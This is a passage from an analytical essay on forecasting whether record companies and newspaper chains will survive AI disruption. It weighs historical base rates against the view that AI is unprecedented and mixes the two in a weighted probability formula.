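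Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem affects every account of probability informative enough to guide a decision, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief. He thinks part of the problem goes away if people always state what a probability is conditional on. A company's chance of survival given that it makes records can then differ from its chance given that it owns a huge catalogue, without contradiction. He concedes that this leaves a practical problem, since an investor still has to decide which probability to bet on.

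### One record company in three classes

A large record company belongs to at least three classes for which there are counts.

| Class | Cases | Business still among the leaders | Still independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record companies, from radio to streaming | 18 | 78% | 22% |
| Owners of a large, legally protected catalogue | 29 | 86% | 28% |
| Top firms in markets where a new technology beat the old one | 20 | 60% | Not counted |

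The last row, from Sood and Tellis's study of seven markets, is only roughly comparable because they followed just the top firm in each market, and for much longer than 15 years. The first row depends heavily on one episode. Without the four record companies that faced radio, 13 of the remaining 14 businesses (93%) stayed among the leaders. So an analyst could defend any figure from 60% to 93% for the same company with correct arithmetic.

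*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* offers a partial solution for people who make very many predictions at once. A bank that forecasts defaults for 100,000 borrowers can look for groups in which its forecasts went wrong and correct them. This reduces the errors overall, but it doesn't settle the right probability for any single borrower. A pension fund with a stake in one record company needs the probability for a single case, and there have been too few media disruptions for anyone to correct forecasts the way the bank does.

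### The case for the comparison

Optimists about the music industry argue that it has survived similar disruptions before. In *The Past is Prologue*, Peters (2025), general counsel of the independent label EMPIRE, says he thinks copyright law and people's love of music have protected the industry each time a new technology arrived. Because the law seldom anticipates an invention, its maker either gets a license first or launches without one. Rights holders defend their existing income, often in court, until a settlement or a new law lets everyone earn something. Peters traces this pattern through four fights between 1990 and 2010, over digital recorders, internet radio, on-demand streaming and Apple's iTunes store.

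The fight over recorders began in 1987, when Sony introduced a digital tape that could make perfect copies. Record companies and electronics makers agreed in Athens in 1989 that the machines would not make copies of copies. Songwriters had no part in that agreement and would have earned nothing from it, so the lyricist Sammy Cahn and several publishers sued Sony. Their settlement led to the royalty that Congress passed in 1992.

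Internet radio is more relevant to AI. American radio stations had never needed a license from record companies to play their recordings, because Congress regarded airplay as promotion. In 1995, well before most people could receive digital transmissions, Congress gave the companies a right over them. That right is a large part of why Spotify needed the major labels' permission to open in the United States in 2011. Nobody settled in advance whether AI training needs a license, and American courts are still deciding.

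Peters chose four disputes that ended in a deal. File sharing is not among them, although he opens with a 2004 appeals ruling in a file-sharing case, in which the judge wrote that time and market forces often restore the balance. The Supreme Court overturned that ruling a year later, and worldwide music revenue kept falling until 2014. Peters also describes an industry, and an industry can recover under new owners. In *What's Past Is Prologue* (2025), a panel of lawyers and technologists compared AI with file sharing and expected AI to be at least as disruptive. Jennifer Jenkins, a law professor, takes a longer view in Duke Law's *Jennifer Jenkins on why music copyright law remains “a moving target”* (2025) and treats AI as the latest turn in music's history of creative destruction.

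In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, whose far-reaching effects took decades. They argue that after AI models improve, companies still have to build products from them, people and organizations have to adopt those products and rearrange their work, and there is a limit to how fast each step can happen. They call this their median expectation and attach no probabilities to it. AI has become far more capable since they wrote, but their argument is mostly about adoption, so better models don't refute it.

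If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will spread slowly, incumbents have time to adapt. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* report that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor analyze highly consequential tasks separately, because hospitals and banks adopt new tools slowly when errors are dangerous. Their argument is weakest in media, though, because a bad song endangers no one and can be uploaded without a regulator's approval.

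In the Financial Times article *Investors are betting on AI chaos. History suggests otherwise*, Waters (2026) makes an investor's version of the case, with plenty of counterarguments. He recalls that in the late 1990s people expected internet start-ups to wipe out established companies, but most of the start-ups ran out of money first. Walmart looked like Amazon's next victim, but it rebuilt its business around online sales, spending $3.3 billion on the retailer Jet.com in 2016 alone, and its market value recently passed $1 trillion.

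Walmart is only one of the retailers that faced Amazon, and three others, Sears, Borders and Toys "R" Us, went bankrupt. Waters also gives reasons to expect newcomers to do better this time. AI lets them run with far fewer people, while established firms often charge by the hour or by the employee and would lose income by automating. He cites Casetext, a legal research company that scrapped its product plans and started again after getting early access to OpenAI's GPT-4 model. A venture capitalist tells him that a huge company could hardly do that, but Thomson Reuters got the result without the upheaval by buying Casetext for $650 million in 2023. Choudary (2026), in *Why New Technologies Don’t Transform Incumbents*, sides with the venture capitalist and argues that older companies change one thing at a time while challengers rethink how the work gets done.

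Goldman Sachs found in a century of American data that periods of faster technical progress usually coincided with growing sales concentration and profit margins among the largest companies, according to The Wealth Advisor's *History suggest AI reshaping companies may favor largest and most established*. This is weaker evidence for incumbent survival than it seems, because the largest companies at the end of such a period may not be those that led at the start. Online advertising, for example, became very concentrated, but newspapers got little of it.

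### The case against it

Doug Shapiro, a former Time Warner executive, accepts that history is useful but thinks AI is basically different from earlier media technologies. In *Infinite Content* (2025), he argues that most disruptive media technologies, including the internet, lowered the cost of distributing works, while generative AI lowers the cost of creating them. If he is right, the record of incumbents that lost control of distribution but survived by making works people wanted may be misleading, because AI threatens the part of the business they relied on.

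Shapiro (2026) expects value to move to challengers and consumers but doesn't conclude that incumbents are finished. Shapiro also expects value to move to two things an incumbent could own: whatever becomes scarcer when works are plentiful, such as a reliable guide to them, and a bottleneck that everybody must pass through. Online search, for example, started as a useful service from many companies and became a bottleneck once Google dominated it.

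He also doubts that AI will enlarge the media market, because people no longer spend more time with media each year. A forecast of incumbents' revenue depends mainly on whether he is right. Mobile games brought in people who had never owned a console, and console games still grew. If AI doesn't bring in new people, its makers can grow only by taking time and money from somebody else. Getting this forecast wrong is expensive. In 2008 two divisions of Time Warner met to discuss buying Netflix, and one executive thought $5 billion would be enough. By January 2026 Netflix was worth about $400 billion, and Comcast, Disney, Warner Bros. Discovery, Fox and Paramount were together worth $430 billion.

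Other forecasters expect AI to do much more than make cheap songs. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of American adults and the staff of Anthropic, the AI company for which the paper was written. Most of the staff think AI could handle at least 80% of their current work by 2030, but only one in twenty American workers thinks so about their own job. The staff know the technology better than most people, but they also work for a company that sells it, and much of their work is writing software, which AI does especially well. In July 2026, economists and technology leaders warned that AI could cause large-scale job losses (Bramwell, 2026, *Economists, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Bring 'Large-Scale Job Displacement' and Other Risks*). Prospect, a British magazine, contrasts Narayanan and Kapoor with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects AI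 to outperform people at nearly all work within years.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes their logic more than their facts. It grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually, at least at first, but denies that this makes AI the same kind of thing as earlier technologies. The objection is sound, because the comparison with earlier technologies is meant to predict what eventually happens to incumbents, and a gradual start only indicates how long they have.

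The historian Adam Tooze argues in *Against historic normalization* (2026) that people in uncertain times reach for stories that have already ended tolerably, such as the Cold War, and so underestimate how new their situation is. He is writing about world politics, but the warning fits Peters, who says openly that copyright and the love of music offer some comfort. It fits the count of 52 firms less well, because only 14 of them were still independent leaders after 15 years.

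### Six alleged differences

The claim that AI has no precedent usually combines several claims, and each of them has some precedent.

| Alleged difference | Closest earlier case | How the incumbents fared |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes the work | Cheap re-recordings of film songs in India | The Gramophone Company lost most of its market, and EMI gave up control |
| Developers train it on the catalogue | Radio stations playing records without paying | One of four record companies still a leader |
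| It affects every link at once | The internet and newspapers, three links of five | Eight of ten businesses still leaders, three of them independent |
| It spreads fast | Television, from 9% to 87% of American homes in ten years | Two of four radio networks independent, one absorbed |
| Its makers are richer than the incumbents | Sony and Matsushita in the 1980s | They bought two record majors and two studios, all still leaders in 1995 |
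| Its abilities keep improving | Typesetting, through three new kinds of machine | Newcomers displaced the established makers once |

AI goes further than earlier changes in music production because it can do without a performer altogether. In India, the newcomer T-Series sold passable substitutes for an incumbent's songs, but it still had to pay singers. Home computers, a better-documented case, made recording so cheap that millions of people now release their own music. The three majors still had about 80% of the American market for recent releases in 2025, because getting heard remained expensive. *AI and the Sound of Music* describes a long line of inventions for making music, and musicians used most of them. When drum machines replaced session drummers, record companies saved the drummers' fees, so cheaper production hurts some workers before it hurts the firm that hires them. Nobody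 has yet seen how listeners respond when most new songs are made without performers.

**Training on the catalogue.** Newcomers have often built businesses on incumbents' works without permission, and incumbents fared worst where the law allowed it. In an older example, the US Supreme Court held in 1908 that player-piano rolls were not copies of the sheet music. The next year Congress required roll manufacturers to pay a small fixed fee per roll, but a publisher that had licensed a song to one manufacturer could not refuse the others. A similar rule for AI would give record companies an income but not the power to refuse a licence, which was what made Spotify pay them so well.

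A record company that removes its songs from Spotify damages the service the same day, but it can't remove them from an AI model that a developer has already trained. This limit is new with AI, and it means the company has the most power before training starts or when a court can order the developer to start again. Warner got Suno to replace its old models, but only after a lawsuit.

The past episodes give no sign that incumbents do worse when a technology affects more links at once, though there are too few episodes to rule it out. Tape mainly affected one link, and 13 of 15 businesses stayed among the leaders. Radio also mainly affected one, but three of four record companies lost their place. The internet affected three of a newspaper's five links, and eight of ten large newspaper businesses still ranked among the leaders, though in a much smaller industry.

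However, no earlier technology threatened all five links. Survivors typically lost one link and survived on another. The major record companies, for example, lost control of copying but survived on their rights. Shapiro, in *Media Economics*, raises the possibility that AI will also decide what people find. If one company's assistant made songs and recommended them, and that company collected the subscription, a record company would have little left but its old recordings.

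Radio and television each reached most American homes within about fifteen years, and file sharing had millions of users within three. NBC and CBS benefited from television's rapid spread because they owned the stations and networks it spread through. AI has also spread widely, but so far most companies use it only lightly. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on jobs or productivity over the past three years. The survey is good evidence about firms in general, but it would miss individuals who also compete with record companies, such as a teenager who uploads fifty AI songs in an afternoon.

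The companies building AI are very rich, but their wealth matters less to a media incumbent than whether they need its works. Shapiro notes that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent $236 billion on equipment and buildings in 2024, with nearly all of the increase due to AI. That is more than seven times the worldwide revenue of recorded music in 2025, and Pershing Square's $64 billion bid for Universal was a little over a quarter of that spending. RCA was the first rich technology company to buy a record major, in 1929, and Sony and Matsushita followed about sixty years later. Rich newcomers that needed incumbents' works have usually bought the incumbents, often at a good price. Google was rich too, but it needed nothing that a newspaper could refuse to sell, and it bought no newspapers.

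**Continuing improvement.** Earlier technologies also kept changing. The typesetting makers survived two of three changes of machine, helped by their fonts. Shapiro recalls asking Clayton Christensen in 2011 for a company that had come through disruption and being told IBM. IBM had moved from mainframes to minicomputers, then to personal computers, then to services, although by 2011 it had missed the internet and mobile phones. These firms had years between changes. AI models change every few months, so a tool may be obsolete by the time a firm has adapted to it.

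MIT researchers found that AI is improving steadily across many workplace tasks at once, not in sudden jumps, according to MIT Sloan's *How will AI automation hit*. This gives firms time to prepare, but it also means that no task is safe from automation for long. A record company that licensed its music to an AI service for a fixed fee would repeat the studios' mistake with Netflix, this time with a product that may improve much faster. A short license with a share of revenue is therefore worth more than it would be for a technology that had stopped improving.

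Training on the catalogue and the threat to every link look the most novel of the six, then, and speed and wealth the least.

### Are social platforms the closest match?

The rise of social platforms shares more of these features with AI than any other episode does. Users supplied unlimited free material, and the platforms chose what people saw and sold the advertising beside it. The platforms kept changing the rules, and their owners became far richer than any publisher. *Infinite Content*, a set of notes on an interview with Shapiro, credits YouTube with 20,000 times as many hours of video as Hollywood produces. Shapiro expects YouTube and generative AI together to be the next wave of disruption.

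If the newspaper leaders of 2005 are the right class, a large media firm has an 80% chance of staying among the leaders and a 30% chance of staying independent. Both figures are close to the averages for all 52 firms, so choosing this class hardly changes the forecast, but it does make the forecast less certain. With only ten firms from one industry, the range is 49% to 94% for staying among the leaders and 11% to 60% for staying independent. The newspaper class differs from the others in revenue, since a company could keep its rank while the whole industry lost most of its advertising income. An investor who picks social platforms as the precedent therefore has more reason to worry about how much a leading position will be worth in 2037 than about which firms will hold one.

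The comparison also fits some firms better than others. It fits local newspapers closely, since chatbots now take readers who used to arrive through search, much as feeds once decided who saw an article. For a record company, it leaves out the dispute over training AI on its songs. The Indian cassette market, where a newcomer sold cheap legal versions of the incumbent's own songs, may be a closer precedent. Hollywood has competed with YouTube for twenty years without losing its hold on expensive films, but that history doesn't show whether AI will let individuals make those too.

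### A forecast for two firms

An analyst who finds both cases partly convincing can mix them. Let *w* be the probability that the past episodes still apply to media firms. Then:

P = *w* × P(class) + (1 − *w*) × P(scenario)

P(class) is the chance of the outcome based on past cases, and P(scenario) is its chance if AI has no useful precedent. In that scenario, before late 2037, AI can make, recommend and sell most new works more cheaply than any existing media firm. The inputs below are illustrative, and readers can replace them with their own.

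The past episodes can be used to estimate whether a record major and a chain of local newspapers will each still be among their industry's leaders in November 2037, under any owner. The base rate for all 52 firms is 73%. It was 86% for firms with a large protected catalogue and 57% for the rest. Because that difference could be chance, it is reasonable to move each estimate only halfway from 73% to its group's rate. That gives about 80% for the record major and 65% for the newspaper chain. The chain's falling search traffic justifies taking off another five points, which gives 60%.

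In the no-precedent scenario, the record major still owns songs that people have loved for decades, so its chance of survival might be 50%. The newspaper chain has no comparable asset, so its chance might be 20%. With *w*, the weight on the past episodes being a valid guide, at 0.7, the chain's forecast is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20, or 48%, and the record major's is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50, or 71%.

A pension fund may care more about whether the record major stays independent. The class rate for catalogue owners is 28%, and the scenario rate might be 15%.

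| *w* | Newspaper chain still a leader | Record major still a leader | Record major still independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 56% | 77% | 27% |
| 0.7 | 48% | 71% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 65% | 22% |
| 0.3 | 32% | 59% | 19% |

Lowering *w* by 0.1 moves a forecast by a tenth of the gap between its two inputs. That is four points for the newspaper chain, three for whether the record major stays among the leaders, and little more than one for whether it stays independent. Whether AI is unprecedented therefore matters a good deal to someone lending to a newspaper chain but very little to someone asking whether Universal will have the same owners in 2037. Leading media firms lost their independence so often in the past that a radically new technology can't make the forecast for independence much worse.

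A lower *w* can also raise the forecast. This would happen if AI companies in the no-precedent scenario needed famous songs and paid heavily for them, so that the record major's chance of staying among the leaders there was 90%. The claim that AI is unprecedented therefore does not by itself lower a firm's forecast, because the effect depends on how that firm would fare without a precedent.

Having so few past cases causes more uncertainty than the choice of *w*. The base rate is 73%, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 88% after accounting for firms that shared the same disruption. At a *w* of 0.7, varying the base rate across that range moves the record major's forecast by 26 points, compared with 12 points for changing *w* from 0.9 to 0.5.

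Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor might set *w* at 0.9 or higher. Someone who shares the expectations of Anthropic's staff would set it lower, but perhaps not as low as it first seems, because the past could remain a fair guide even if AI becomes powerful. For example, AI could do most office work by 2030 while people still want the same songs, and the past would then still be a fair guide to the company that owns them. A value of 0.7 gives the past more weight than the scenario, because most of the alleged differences have partial precedents, but leaves a substantial chance that the combination is new.

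### What should change the weight

Evidence should move *w* according to how much more likely it is under one view than under the other. When *w* is 0.7, the odds that AI will follow the past pattern are 7 to 3. An event that is twice as likely in the no-precedent scenario changes the odds to 7 to 6, which lowers *w* to 0.54 and the newspaper chain's forecast from 48% to 42%. An event that is twice as likely under the past pattern changes the odds to 14 to 3, which raises *w* to 0.82 and the forecast to 53%.

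The most informative evidence is what people choose to hear, watch and read. Shapiro's list of the main unknowns about generative AI includes how realistic it will get, how much labor it will save and whether consumers will accept it. Acceptance matters most here because it determines whether AI is a cheap tool or a replacement. Genuine plays of AI-made songs were less than half a percent of listening on Deezer in April 2026. If they reached 10% within a few years, cheap home recording would no longer look like a good precedent, and *w* should fall sharply. A hit film made mostly by AI and without a studio would have a similar effect on forecasts for Hollywood. If AI-made songs still account for around 1% of listening in 2030, *w* should rise.

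Evidence from surveys of ordinary companies will take longer to arrive. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% over the next three years and to cut jobs by 0.7%. Effects close to those numbers would support Narayanan and Kapoor, but job losses ten times as large would not. The prediction by Anthropic's staff is for 2030, when it should be fairly clear whether AI can do 80% of the work they were doing in 2026.

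Some important news should change P(class) but not *w*. A ruling that AI companies need a license to train on recordings would put the record majors in the position they had with Spotify, and a ruling that they don't would put them closer to the position of newspapers facing Craigslist. Both situations have precedents, so the forecaster should switch to a different set of past cases but trust the past as much as before. The same applies if a record company borrows heavily, since EMI and Tribune are precedents for that.

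Share prices deserve less attention. In February 2026 Algorhythm, a Florida company that had moved from karaoke machines into AI, announced that its software could eliminate wasted truck journeys. Shares in American transport companies plunged, Waters reports. Algorhythm had been worth about $2 million in January, less than any other company on the Nasdaq, and its chief executive later said the calculation behind the claim was only an illustration.
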